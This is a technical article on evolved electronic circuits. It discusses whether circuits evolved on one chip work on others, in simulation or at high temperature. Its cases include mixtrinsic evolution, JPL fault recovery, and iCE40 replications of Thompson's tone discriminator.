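In mixtrinsic evolution, the program scores some members of the population on a real chip (intrinsic evaluation) and others in simulation (extrinsic evaluation). It can mix the two within one generation or switch between them from one generation to the next. A circuit that works only on the chip or only in simulation may get a high score at first, but the program is likely to test its descendants the other way.

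For example, suppose one circuit scores 1.00 on the chip and 0.20 in simulation, while a rival scores 0.85 in both. The first circuit scores higher whenever the program tests both circuits on the chip. But if each of its descendants is equally likely to be tested on the chip or in simulation, a line of descent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding the simulator for ten generations. Over many generations, its average score would be 0.60, compared with the rival's 0.85. A circuit that exploits an error in the simulator would likewise lose its advantage when its descendants were tested on the chip. This method fails if the program keeps sending the same family of circuits to the same test.

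Stoica and colleagues report that the method solved the portability problem in experiments with a field programmable transistor array, a chip whose programmable switches connect individual transistors. This is portability between a chip and a simulated model, not between different chips. A circuit that works in both is less likely to depend on a quirk of one chip, because the model does not contain that quirk. But if the model represents only typical components at one temperature, the circuit may still fail on an unusual chip or a hot one.

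Simulation also removes much of the speed advantage of testing on hardware. In *Evolvable Hardware*, Stoica describes a converter that takes 100,000 samples a second. On a chip, it responds within 10 microseconds, but he considers one second optimistic for a SPICE simulation. If a run had 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, simulating half of them at one second each would take about 35 hours. Testing the other half on a chip would take just over a second in total, excluding the time to load the circuits.

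Mixtrinsic evolution penalises circuits that rely on any physical effect missing from the model, even one that is the same on every chip. The original tone discriminator would have scored badly in every simulation Thompson and Layzell tried. Gordon and Bentley note that Stoica and colleagues also suggested reversing the method to reward circuits that behave differently on a chip and in simulation. The search would then favour the kind of unmodelled behaviour Thompson had found.

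### Evolved logic gates on a second chip

In *Intrinsic Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using a CMOS FPTA Chip*, Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel (2003) of the University of Heidelberg tested whether circuits evolved on one chip worked on another. They used their own transistor array, a chip with 256 cells. Each cell can act as a single transistor whose width and length the program sets. They evolved six types of logic gate on a block of 5 by 5 cells, with 100 runs for each type.

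The program tested each candidate with 512 pairs of input voltages and measured how far its output was from the correct 0 or 5 volts. A run of 5,000 generations with 50 candidates each took about half an hour. Thompson's run tested as many candidates but took two to three weeks, at 5 seconds per candidate instead of about 7 milliseconds.

The search often found good NOR and NAND gates, and less often good OR and AND gates. No run produced a perfect XOR gate, which outputs a 1 only when its inputs differ, or a perfect XNOR gate, which outputs a 1 only when they match. The gates that were harder to evolve also need more transistors in textbook designs: four for NOR and NAND, six for OR and AND, and ten for XOR and XNOR.

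Langeheine and colleagues then tested the evolved gates on a second chip. The vast majority, including the successful ones, had similar errors on both chips. The best NAND gate had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 44 millivolts, less than 1% of the 5-volt range. The researchers concluded that the gates were at least minimally robust to manufacturing differences.

These gates became portable even though the search did not use several chips. The task probably helped, because a logic gate's correct output depends only on its present inputs, so the circuit does not have to measure time. The scoring also helped, because an input counted as low below 1.7 volts and as high above 3.3 volts. The voltage at which a gate switched could therefore differ between chips by more than a volt without causing an error. The tone discriminator also had a margin, but its timing depended on a physical property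 that nobody identified.

The Heidelberg researchers still had to prevent their circuits from relying on timing. If the input voltages followed a regular sequence, a circuit could exploit the pattern and give the right outputs without working as a gate. Presenting the inputs in random order was necessary and sufficient to stop this. But the researchers warn that random ordering can't rule out instabilities that take longer to appear than the test lasts.

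They also compared the best evolved gates with simulations of textbook designs. This comparison indicates how close the evolved gates came to conventional performance, but it does not test whether they would work in simulation.

### Conditions that the tests leave out

Five or ten chips can cover only a small part of an operational envelope. Even if each of the seven conditions on Thompson's list had only two extreme values, there would be 128 combinations. The program could test each chip with several loads and in several positions, but each test would lengthen the run.

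Testing a circuit only at the extremes is reasonable when its behaviour changes steadily between them, as the tone discriminator's seems to have done with temperature. But a circuit can work at both extremes and fail in the middle. Suppose it produces a 4 kHz output from the difference between two internal frequencies. One stays at 10.000 MHz, while the other falls from 10.004 MHz when the chip is cold to 9.996 MHz when it is hot. The difference is 4 kHz at both extremes, but at some temperature in between it is zero and the output stops.

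A circuit can also fail gradually outside the tested range. Tech Briefs describes an AND gate evolved for 27 °C that produced a spurious response, which grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C. The engineers evolved a new gate for the higher temperature.

Varied tests do not always lead to general solutions. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's results with an attempt by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. There are only 64 possible inputs, but the search did not find a general multiplier when it tested circuits on a fixed selection of them or on a new random selection in every generation.

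The difference is probably in how well one test result predicts another. A circuit that works at 30 and 40 °C will often work at 35 °C, because its components' properties change gradually, but a circuit that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly may still get 3 by 6 wrong. Miller and Thomson had more success with square roots when the missing cases concerned only the least significant bits, which had little effect on the score. Testing at selected points is therefore more promising for temperature and voltage than for conditions whose effects are unrelated, such as different kinds of electrical interference.

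### Does robustness give up the efficiency?

Unconstrained evolution was supposed to use silicon more efficiently than conventional design. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his tone discriminator used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. A circuit that works on any chip may save less silicon.

A circuit scored on many chips does not have to become digital. It cannot depend on properties that vary too much between chips, but it can still use analogue effects that are similar on every chip, or combine two effects whose variations cancel out. Such compensation may take many extra components. In Layzell's example, an ordinary amplifier needs about four times as many external components to tolerate differences between transistors.

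The two circuits are hard to compare because the 2000 experiment provided a stable clock and the 1996 one did not. Gordon and Bentley do not report how many cells the later circuit used. Even if it used few cells, a fair comparison would have to count the oscillator that supplied its clock and compare the circuit with a human design that had the same clock.

Reconfigurable chips are also inherently inefficient. In the Heidelberg array, a transistor that would normally occupy 20 to 200 square micrometres needs a cell of 40,000, mostly because of the circuitry that makes it programmable. The group's measurements suggest that an inverter on the array is about 100 times slower than a comparable one built directly in the same manufacturing process. A compact evolved circuit would save the most silicon if a manufacturer could build it as a fixed circuit, without the programmable switches.

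But removing the switches changes the resistances and capacitances that were present during evolution, so the circuit would have to keep working through one more change of hardware. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues write in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* that no circuit with an evolved layout of connections had been fabricated before theirs. Until then, nobody knew how robust or portable such circuits would be in permanent silicon.

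## What do restricting the search and re-evolving in place achieve?

Besides scoring circuits on several chips, engineers have tried two ways of dealing with poor portability. One is to restrict the search to circuits that follow the rules of digital design. The other is to accept that an evolved circuit suits one chip under one set of conditions, and to evolve a new one when the conditions change.

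### Logic without loops, or with a clock

A feed-forward circuit has no feedback. The program numbers the gates and lets each one take its inputs only from the circuit's inputs or from gates with lower numbers, so a signal can never return to a gate it has already passed. The digital abstraction then holds for a simple reason:

1. The circuit's inputs change and then stay constant.
2. Gate 1 depends only on those inputs, so it settles to a fixed value within one gate delay.
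3. Gate 2 depends only on the inputs and gate 1, so it settles at most one delay later, and so on through the circuit. Glitches may occur along the way, but they die out because no loop can keep them going.
4. The test equipment waits until the slowest path has had time to settle, and only then reads the output.

If the longest path has ten gates, a chip with 5-nanosecond gates settles within 50 nanoseconds, and one with 1-nanosecond gates settles within 10. Equipment that reads the output after 100 nanoseconds gets the same answer from both.

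The circuit has no memory, so its output depends only on its present inputs. It could not solve Thompson's tone task, because both tones consist of the same two input values.

A clocked circuit can have memory because the rules allow feedback through flip-flops. Between ticks it behaves like a feed-forward circuit, so the same argument applies as long as the clock period is longer than the slowest path. The circuit can count ticks, but it cannot use glitches, beating between free-running loops, or charge slowly leaking from a wire.

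In conventional designs, the margin between the slowest path and the clock can be very large. *Operating Beyond FPGA Tool Limitations* (Rowlings, Tyrrell and Trefzer, 2021) measured this margin for a 32-bit multiplier placed at eight positions on one modern Xilinx FPGA. The design software gave maximum clock speeds of 50 to 53 MHz. At 30 °C, the first errors appeared between 98 and 103 MHz, depending on the position. At 125 °C, which is 40 °C above the chip's rated limit, they appeared between 93 and 100 MHz.

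The eight copies differed physically by about 5% at 30 °C, but at 50 MHz this did not affect their answers. Thompson's best circuit, by contrast, got worse when he moved it to other cells. The multiplier gives up speed for this tolerance, since at its official speed it used only about half of what this chip could do. The margin may be smaller on other chips. Rowlings and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer sold them a higher-grade chip under a lower rating, and they ran the multipliers one at a time, which produces less heat than running them together.

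### Evolving a layer on top of the chip

Another restriction is to give the search larger functional blocks instead of gates. For an image filter, a block might take two 8-bit pixel values and output the larger one. Engineers design and check the inside of each block, and mutation can change only the choice of blocks and the connections between them. The search often finds simple solutions faster this way because it doesn't have to evolve a comparison from dozens of gates, but it can find only circuits that can be built from those blocks.

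Random configuration bits could damage later FPGAs, though not the XC6216, so engineers had a further reason to restrict the search. Many researchers therefore used a virtual reconfigurable circuit, an evolvable layer built from ordinary logic on top of an FPGA. The layer contains functional blocks, multiplexers that select each block's inputs, and registers that hold the multiplexers' settings. During the search, the FPGA's own configuration stays the same, and each candidate is a new set of values in the registers.

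The layer keeps the digital abstraction valid as follows:

1. The engineer arranges the blocks so that signals can only move forward between clocked registers.
2. The design software finds the slowest path that any combination of settings could produce, and the engineer sets the clock to allow for it.
3. The genetic algorithm writes new settings. These can only select paths that the software has already checked, so no genotype can create an unclocked loop or join two outputs.
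4. The output register takes in a value at the tick, after the signals have settled.

The search can still produce a bad filter, but not oscillating loops like the tone discriminator's. The same settings should also work on any FPGA that can run the layer at the chosen speed.

In *An evolvable hardware system in Xilinx Virtex II Pro FPGA*, Vašíček and Sekanina (2007) used such a layer to evolve image filters. The genetic algorithm ran on a processor built into the FPGA, so one chip held both the search and the circuits under test.

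*Evolutionary Functional Recovery in Virtual Reconfigurable Circuits* names area as the main disadvantage. Choosing one of 16 signals takes 15 two-way multiplexers for each bit. A block with two 8-bit inputs would need 2 × 8 × 15 = 240 multiplexers to select its inputs, where a fixed circuit would have plain wires. Changing some of the FPGA's own configuration as well, in a controlled way, can reduce the area needed. *Low-Level Flexible Architecture with Hybrid Reconfiguration for Evolvable Hardware* (2015) combines the two methods.

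*Evolutionary Functional Recovery in Virtual Reconfigurable Circuits* found these systems less sensitive to faults than one would expect given their larger size. A likely reason is that many of the multiplexers carry signals that the current circuit does not use, so a fault in one of them changes nothing.

### Simulated gates that are noisy or broken

Morten Hartmann of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and his colleagues took a middle course by evolving circuits in simulation, where no chip's quirks could affect the result, but with imperfect simulated gates.

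The work began with Miller and Hartmann, in *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance*. Their "messy" gate is a two-way multiplexer with an added error:

y = a(1 − c) + bc + mr.

Here a and b are the data inputs, c is the control input, r is a random number between −1 and 1, and m sets the size of the error. If m is 0 and the inputs are all 0 or 1, the gate acts as an ordinary multiplexer. Unlike a real gate, a messy gate never saturates, so errors can build up. With m = 0.25, two gates in a row can turn a 1 into 0.5, which is the boundary between 0 and 1.

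The feed-forward circuits had to multiply two 2-bit numbers. There are 16 possible inputs and four output bits, so a perfect circuit gets 64 bits right. The program tested each candidate with 15 sets of random errors and stopped when one got all 64 bits right with every set. Evolution took about 2,000 generations on average with perfect gates and more than 30,000 with m = 0.25. The circuits that evolved with more noise worked better when Miller and Hartmann increased the noise further. They also tended to be smaller, probably because every extra gate adds another error.

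In another experiment, each gate kept the same random error throughout a run, much as a real gate has its own fixed quirks, so the search could adapt a circuit to those errors. Some of the resulting multipliers had only six gates, although the smallest multiplier made from perfect gates of this kind appears to need seven. If seven is the true minimum, the six-gate circuits would fail with perfect gates. They depended on their gates' particular errors, as the tone discriminator depended on its silicon. Giving the gates new random errors in each test discourages this dependence, as does scoring circuits on several chips.

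The researchers also tested circuits with stuck-at faults, in which a gate's output stays at one value whatever its inputs. They found no clear benefit from evolving small circuits with noise, but 30-gate circuits evolved with noise got worse more gradually than those evolved without it. To obtain such large circuits, however, the researchers had to reward size and accept some circuits that made mistakes even without faults. Miller and Hartmann add in *Untidy Evolution* that including faults in the score produced stronger fault tolerance but required more computation.

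In *Evolution of fault-tolerant and noise-robust digital designs* (2004), Hartmann and Haddow extended the tests to adders and multipliers, using a simulator that represented some analogue properties. These circuits also degraded gradually as noise and the gate failure rate increased.

A simulation lets researchers inspect every detail and check the final design mathematically, which nobody could do for the tone discriminator. But Miller and Hartmann did not intend their gate as a model of feasible electronics, so its tolerance may not carry over to silicon. The tasks were also small. Haddow, Djupdal and Hartmann (2007) write in *Addressing the Metric Challenge* that the field, including their own work, mostly addresses relatively simple designs that one could regard as "toy problems".

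### Evolving around a broken switch

Researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wanted electronics that could survive long space missions, during which nobody can replace a damaged part. They evolved circuits on field-programmable transistor arrays and re-evolved them when something went wrong.

In *Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2000) used an early array with eight transistors and 24 switches per cell. They joined two cells through six more switches and created faults by forcing these six open or closed. They evolved an analogue multiplier in the SPICE simulator and an XNOR gate on real chips.

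On the chips, a population of 200 produced a correct XNOR gate after 60 generations. The best circuit then failed under four of the six faults. For two of these, another member of the population still worked, as had happened when Thompson moved his population to new cells. For the other two, the researchers resumed the search with the fault in place. In one case, recovery took 30 generations (6,000 tests), about half as many as a search from a random population. If each test covered one full 20-millisecond cycle of the slower input, the tests took about two minutes.

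In the simulated multiplier, three of the six faults required further evolution, which took between 60 and 100 generations. The original run had taken 60, so re-evolving was no faster in these cases.

Keymeulen and colleagues compared this approach with including faults in the score from the start. They gave each XNOR candidate the average of its scores without a fault and with each of three faults. The best circuit worked under all three, but its diagram showed that the search had already set the three switches to the positions the faults forced them into, so the faults changed nothing. When the researchers forced the switches the opposite way, the circuit still coped but performed worse, so it had not become tolerant of broken switches in general.

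Re-evolution gave better results in nine of ten comparisons, with an average advantage of 9.5%, and needed 57% fewer tests. But the circuit that evolved with faults keeps working when one of those faults occurs, with no need to detect it or search for a replacement.

These faults were also relatively easy to repair because a switch stuck open has the same effect as a mutation that opens it, so the search had already been trying such changes. Keymeulen and colleagues list faults that do not resemble mutations as future work.

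### Recovering circuits at 230 to 280 °C

The AND gate re-evolved for 180 °C existed only in a JPL simulation. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004), in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, then tested recovery on a real chip. This newer array had 64 cells, each with 14 transistors and 44 switches, as well as capacitors and programmable resistors. About 5,000 bits configured the chip. The researchers could also leave a switch partly open to act as a resistor.

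Researchers evolved three circuits at room temperature, heated the chip with a jet of hot air until each circuit degraded, and then restarted the search at the high temperature.

The rectifier, which passes one half of a wave and holds a constant level during the other half, used two cells. It no longer worked properly at 280 °C, but the search found a replacement at that temperature. The replacement's error score was about 6,000, compared with 4,500 for the original at room temperature and an average of 100,000 for the random starting circuits.

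The amplifier had to double a 50-millivolt wave. One cell contained a conventional amplifier designed by people, and the evolutionary search configured only the three cells in the feedback path around it. The circuit recovered its function at 245 °C.

The filter used ten cells and had to pass a 1 kHz tone while blocking a 10 kHz one. Thompson used the same frequencies, but his circuit had to give a yes-or-no answer instead of a filtered wave. The table converts the reported decibel values into ratios.

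| Filter | Output at 1 kHz, relative to input | Gain at 1 kHz divided by gain at 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Original at 27 °C | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Original at 230 °C | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Re-evolved at 230 °C | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The new filter restored most of the strength of the 1 kHz tone, but it separated the two tones less than half as well as the original had. Two of the circuits therefore recovered well, and the third recovered partially.

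Many of the tests on this system took less than 2 milliseconds, and a typical run took about 20 seconds. Keymeulen and colleagues do not report how long the high-temperature recoveries took. Run time depends heavily on the task. 10,000 tests take 20 seconds at 2 milliseconds each, but would take nearly 14 hours at 5 seconds each, the length of Thompson's tests.

Above 280 °C, the switches stopped responding and acted as fixed resistors regardless of the control voltage. The search then cannot change the circuit, even if the transistors could still form a useful one. The surface of Venus, one of the places JPL had in mind, is above 460 °C. The researchers suggest materials such as silicon carbide for higher temperatures and point out that failure rates and lifetimes will limit real applications more than whether a chip works briefly in a test.

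### Who tests the new circuit?

The processor that ran the search and scored the circuits stayed at room temperature throughout the JPL heating tests. On a spacecraft it might be as hot as the array, and any error in its measurements would affect which circuits it selected. If its voltage converter read 10% too low when hot, a search for an amplifier that turns 50 millivolts into 100 would favour one that produces 111. The converter would measure that output as 100, so the circuit would get a perfect score.

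In 2000, Keymeulen and colleagues at JPL were already asking how to protect the search mechanism from faults and where to compute and store the fitness function. In *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers*, Kumar (2005) describes the one remaining problem as the need for a processor that does not degrade substantially. He reports tests of the processor's voltage converters from −180 to 120 °C, but the arrays recovered at temperatures far above 120 °C.

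Shielding only the processor makes sense if it is much smaller or easier to protect than the circuits it repairs. If engineers must build a reliable digital computer that works in the same heat, they could often use the same technology for the circuit. Re-evolution also needs known test inputs and a way to disconnect the array from other equipment, since a run may try thousands of circuits that don't work.

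A restricted circuit needs a trustworthy evaluator too, but only during design, when engineers can check the test equipment and repeat the measurements. After that, every copy of the chip can use the same configuration. With re-evolution, each device may end up with a different circuit that nobody has examined. Gordon and Bentley report that Stoica and colleagues think this lack of validation rules out evolving critical spacecraft control systems during operation. It is more realistic to use re-evolution for sensors and for processing their data, because a failure there is less dangerous.

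Restricting the search makes evolved circuits easier to check, but engineers still can't always test every input. A 2-bit multiplier has only 16 possible inputs, so an engineer can test them all. A filter that looks at nine 8-bit pixels has 2⁷², so a search that scores filters on a few images can select one that fails on others. The engineer can still be confident that the filter will give the same output for the same pixels on every suitable chip.

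Re-evolution has the advantage in conditions the designers did not foresee, and it can use whatever a damaged chip still does well. It is more efficient only if one ignores the supporting equipment. JPL's complete system, including its processor, filled a box about 20 centimetres square and 8 centimetres deep.

A compromise is to search before launch. Keymeulen and colleagues suggest storing circuits for different temperatures in memory, and NASA Tech Briefs describes covering a wide temperature range with several circuits that each handle a small part of it. Engineers could then test every circuit in advance, and the spacecraft would need only a thermometer and a rule for switching. But a stored circuit would not help with an unexpected fault, and if it depended on the individual chip, the engineers would have to evolve it on the chip they planned to launch.

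### Changing the clock instead of the circuit

Rowlings and colleagues at the University of York proposed a more limited kind of adaptation in 2021. Their circuit, a multiplier, stays the same, and a small network of counting units determines how fast its clock should run. Detectors on the multiplier's 32 output registers send a pulse when a signal arrives too late for the clock tick. The network combines these pulses into a single output whose rate indicates whether to slow the clock.

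In Rowlings and colleagues' test, the first timing errors occurred at 103 MHz. Between the 95–104 MHz and 105–114 MHz clock ranges, the average number of errors rose from 0.5 to 184, and the network's output fell from about 42,000 to 6,600 pulses a second. They demonstrated this signal but left converting it into a new clock setting for later, so they did not show the complete system controlling itself.

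This approach recovers some of the speed that conventional margins waste, and it avoids a difficulty of re-evolution in the field. The detectors check only whether a signal was late, so they don't require the correct product of two numbers. They can check this because the multiplier is clocked, which gives every signal a deadline. The tone discriminator had no clock, so a detector of this kind would have had no deadlines to check.

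## Have the results been reproduced, on chips or in other materials?

Another group soon saw similar effects on an FPGA. In 1998 Huelsbergen and colleagues evolved oscillators from configurations of about 10,000 bits. *Evolution in Materio* describes one oscillator's output as a sawtooth wave between about 1.5 and 3.8 volts, with random spikes above 5 volts, on a chip whose gates normally produce square waves. The same configuration oscillated at a slightly different frequency on another chip.

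The sawtooth is good evidence that the circuit used voltages between logic 0 and 1. The change in frequency is weaker evidence of anything unusual, because a plain ring of inverters would also show a change.

### Why repetition stalled

Repeating the tone discriminator was harder. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 family shortly after Thompson's experiments. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) argues that this halted work of his kind. The XC6200's documentation listed which part of the chip each configuration bit controlled, but manufacturers kept this secret for later chips. Elektor explains that large FPGAs load their configuration from external memory each time they power up, which makes the configuration easy to pirate.

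Researchers could still describe a circuit to the manufacturer's software and let it generate the bits. *Open-source bitstream generation* describes generating the bits as traditionally the only part of FPGA design that outsiders could not openly reproduce. Using the manufacturer's software was far too slow for an evolutionary search. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) reports that compiling a new configuration took hours to days. At one hour each, the 250,000 tests in Thompson's run would have taken more than 28 years.

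Whitley and colleagues acknowledge that the literature usually gives other reasons for the decline, mainly slow tests and the difficulty of scaling up. Thompson encoded the tone discriminator as a string of 1,800 bits. Searching all 4,096 cells of his chip, at 18 bits each, would have required strings of 73,728 bits, and longer strings usually need more tests.

*Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) makes a related objection, that an evolutionary search must be repeated in full for every new circuit. It instead uses a neural network that learns in advance how to correct a circuit's gates. The trained network recovered from more than 99.99% of errors, including error patterns up to five times larger than those in its training, and also worked on larger circuits. This approach uses ordinary logic and is not meant to exploit the chip's physics.

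The two explanations for the decline are compatible. Without documentation, few people could repeat even the small experiment on a newer chip, and they had little reason to try because of the scaling problem. Secrecy was probably not the only obstacle. Project IceStorm, Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser's effort to document the configuration format of Lattice's iCE40 FPGAs, made its first public release in March 2015, but Whitley and colleagues didn't publish their results until six years later.

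### From the XC6216 to the iCE40

Wolf and Lasser worked out the iCE40 format without evolution in mind, but their work gave experimenters the kind of information that Thompson had about the XC6216. Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve clockless circuits on a small iCE40 chip. They tried to match Thompson's setup closely, but the newer chip required several changes.

| | Thompson | Whitley and colleagues |
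|---|---|---|
| Chip | Xilinx XC6216 | Lattice iCE40HX1K |
| Cells open to the search | 10 × 10 | 6 × 16 |
| Neighbours a cell could connect to | 4 | 8 |
| Inputs per cell function | Up to 3 | Up to 2 |
| Signals passing through a cell | Allowed | Blocked |
| Logic elements in each cell | 1 | 8, with 7 disabled |
| Time to load a candidate | Negligible | About 3.5 seconds |

Some of these differences could affect what evolves. In the tone discriminator, two signals passed through the grey cell that mattered most, but the iCE40 arrangement did not allow such routes. Whitley and colleagues say the seven disabled elements in each cell, which are still physically present, might help or hinder the search.

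A complete description of one iCE40 cell takes 864 bits, so 96 cells would need 82,944. The researchers considered this far too many to search, so they limited the connections and functions.

The worst problem for Whitley and colleagues was loading, which took 3.5 seconds per candidate circuit. Loading as many circuits as Thompson tested would have taken ten days, not counting measurement. They evolved populations of 50 for 100 generations, which is 5,000 candidates and about five hours of loading.

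A PC ran the genetic algorithm, and a microcontroller measured the output. Most random circuits scored zero, often because they weren't connected to the output pin. The program therefore began by trying random circuits until one scored above zero, usually within a few dozen attempts, and then created the initial population from that circuit.

### Two tasks and what their formulas rewarded

The first task was meant to produce an output with a large amplitude. The microcontroller took 500 voltage readings x₁, x₂, … x₅₀₀, and the score was

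fitness = (1/500) × Σ |xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁|.

This formula measures how much the voltage changes from one reading to the next, not its amplitude. A wave that takes 100 readings to climb steadily from 0 to 3.3 volts and another 100 to fall back scores about 0.033. A weak signal that jumps by 0.1 volts from each reading to the next scores 0.1, three times as much. Amplifying noise or an outside signal, as some of Layzell's circuits did, would also raise a circuit's score.

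Over the run, the output grew from a faint signal into much larger swings. The score rose in sudden jumps, which Whitley and colleagues attribute to single new connections that joined a group of cells to the output. The circuits did not reach the ideal waveform, a very fast wave of full height, but they did show that evolution worked on the new chip, which was the task's only purpose.

The second task was a pulse oscillator, modelled on the 1 kHz oscillator that Thompson and colleagues had evolved in simulation. The microcontroller counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score was

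fitness = 1 / |f − n|,

where f is the target frequency and n is the count. A circuit that misses by 100 pulses scores 0.01, one that misses by 4 scores 0.25, and one that misses by 1 scores 1. This explains an apparently dramatic event in the run. The best score took 70 generations to reach a quarter of the maximum and then jumped to the maximum within five more, but that corresponds to an improvement from about 4 pulses off to 1.

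Whitley and colleagues call their formula identical to Thompson's, but theirs did not depend on how the pulses were spaced. Thompson's averaged the timing error of each half-cycle, so unevenly spaced pulses lowered the score.

The evolved circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals. Its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz on either side of the target, so it would have scored very low on many further measurements. Its top score may have come from one lucky count. The researchers suggest that the one-second test was too short or the formula too steep.

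### One oscillator on four chips

Before testing how well an evolved circuit transferred, Whitley and colleagues measured how much the chips differed. They designed an oscillator by hand, with every cell in the column passing its signal to the next, and loaded the same configuration onto four chips at room temperature.

| Chip | Frequency | Difference from chip 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.503 MHz | — |
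| 2 | 9.912 MHz | +409 kHz |
| 3 | 9.538 MHz | +35 kHz |
| 4 | 9.365 MHz | −138 kHz |

The fastest chip ran about 6% faster than the slowest. (The text of the paper swaps the differences for chips 2 and 4 and gives one of them as 148 kHz.) Each cell was an AND gate with both inputs connected to the same signal, so the ring contained no inverter and logic alone did not force it to oscillate. At 9.5 MHz, one cycle takes about 105 nanoseconds, which is how long a single pulse would take to travel round all 96 cells if each cell delayed it by about 1.1 nanoseconds.

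The evolved pulse oscillator varied far more than this. On two of three other chips it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, with a completely different waveform. If the circuit had depended only on overall speed, a difference of a few per cent between chips should have changed its frequency by a few per cent. It must have depended on something more delicate, such as a particular balance between delays or a voltage near a gate's switching point.

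The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. When the researchers heated the original chip to about 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to 0 volts. It recovered when the chip cooled. When they put the chip in a refrigerator at 7 °C, the normal output appeared only after several minutes, once the chip had warmed itself up.

These failures are more severe than the 7% loss that Thompson measured when he moved his circuit to other cells. But this is only one evolved circuit, and it was unsteady even where it evolved, so the comparison does not show that newer chips make evolved circuits less portable. The result does confirm, on a different manufacturer's chip, that evolution without a clock can produce a circuit that depends on the particular chip it evolved on.

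### Has anyone evolved the tone discriminator again?

Whitley and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they were still working on evolving a circuit to tell tones apart, and that each run took much longer than runs for their other tasks. The instructions for their free software, *BitstreamEvolution*, list scoring formulas for pulses, for voltage changes and for a combination of the two, but none for telling tones apart.

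The following year, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) reported in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* that they had transferred Thompson's experiment to an iCE40 chip and evolved a tone discriminator on it. They could load over 130 times as many candidates per second as earlier approaches. If those approaches took 3.5 seconds per load, the new method took about 27 milliseconds, and 250,000 loads would take less than two hours. Thompson's five-second tests would still take two weeks for that many candidates, so a fast run also needs shorter tones.

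This second success, on a chip made decades later by another manufacturer, makes it less likely that the original result was a lucky accident or relied on some peculiarity of the XC6216 that no other chip shares.

It does not show that the new circuit works in the same way. The abstract gives no results for other temperatures or a second chip, and does not mention an analysis of the mechanism. Someone would have to repeat Thompson and Layzell's tests on the new circuit to find out whether it also stores the length of a pulse in some unmodelled property. The strangest finding about Thompson's circuit, that it kept track of time while every gate was apparently idle, is still based on one circuit.

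*Evolution in Materio* also mentions an earlier FPGA tone discriminator "very similar" to the original but gives no details. This discriminator may be another circuit from the Sussex group.

Some researchers have since avoided secret formats. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* evolves circuits on a cheap board with a Xilinx Zynq FPGA. Each node in the circuit is a lookup table, a small memory that stores the output for every combination of inputs. The program can rewrite these tables without touching the rest of the configuration, so mutation changes what each node computes but not the wiring. Since the loops have no clock, physical delays can still influence the result.

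The 2024 project compares this with reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a complicated network or material as it is and train only the weights that combine its outputs. The project aimed to improve on that method by evolving the nodes too, in hours or days. Whitley and colleagues had also said they wanted to explore reservoir computing, because an unclocked FPGA and a reservoir are both networks whose response depends on recent inputs.

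### A tone discriminator made from a display

If a search can use properties of silicon that nobody has modelled, it might use other materials too. Julian Miller and Keith Downing proposed this in 2002 and called it evolution in materio. According to New Electronics, they imagined a "programmable matter array" and suggested liquid crystal as a good candidate because a voltage changes how its molecules align.

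Simon Harding and Miller then tried it with an ordinary liquid crystal display. They removed the glass panel from its driver circuit and placed it on a board of programmable switches based on Layzell's idea. The board had 64 connections to the display. The search could leave each connection open or join it to one of eight lines. One line carried the input, one led to the measuring equipment, one was earthed, and five carried constant voltages between −10 and +10 volts. The genotype therefore consisted of 64 numbers from 0 to 8 and the five voltages.

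The 100 Hz and 5 kHz tones came in quarter-second bursts, and the output had to stay below 0.1 volts for the slow tone and above it for the fast one. The score was the percentage of readings on the correct side of that threshold. Thompson's early attempts with a threshold had failed, but here a circuit could improve gradually by being right more of the time.

Each run used 40 candidates and at most 100 generations, and took less than two hours. Some runs failed. The best published result had an unstable output, though mostly high for the fast tone and mostly low for the slow one. The device also had the problem described earlier, in which a working configuration failed when reloaded.

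Harding and Miller assumed that the display was acting as a network of resistors and capacitors, but they said more work was needed to prove that the liquid crystal was responsible. They thought the switches were an unlikely cause because their capacitance, about 20 picofarads, seemed too small to affect such low frequencies.

That argument works for closed switches, but Layzell's radio circuits took their input through an open one. If an open switch on this board also had a resistance of 100 million ohms, 20 picofarads would charge through it with a time constant of 2 milliseconds. Half a cycle lasts 5 milliseconds for the slow tone and 0.1 milliseconds for the fast one, so an open switch could in principle have separated them. The obvious control would be to repeat the search with the display removed or replaced by ordinary resistors and capacitors.

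### Logic gates in disordered materials

Later experimenters often chose materials that stay the same during the search. At Durham University in 2014, Mark Massey and colleagues mixed carbon nanotubes with an insulating polymer and spread the mixture on glass. According to New Electronics, they first used it to solve travelling salesman problems, finding the shortest route through up to ten cities. They later trained it to perform simple logic functions such as a half adder, which adds two bits. The training found useful conducting paths that already existed in the mixture; the voltages did not move the nanotubes.

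In 2015 Bose and colleagues evolved logic gates in a disordered patch of gold nanoparticles. A genetic algorithm set the voltages on electrodes around the patch, and the same patch could act as different gates under different voltages. The patch had to be within a few degrees of absolute zero for the charge of single electrons to control the current.

Researchers have since simulated such networks to find out how common useful settings are. *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality* (2023) tried 20,000 random combinations of voltages on each simulated network of gold particles and calculated how well each combination performed as a gate. Electrodes near the output had the strongest effect on the current, and an asymmetric arrangement seemed to help. Engineers can use such results to decide where to put the electrodes before evolution begins.

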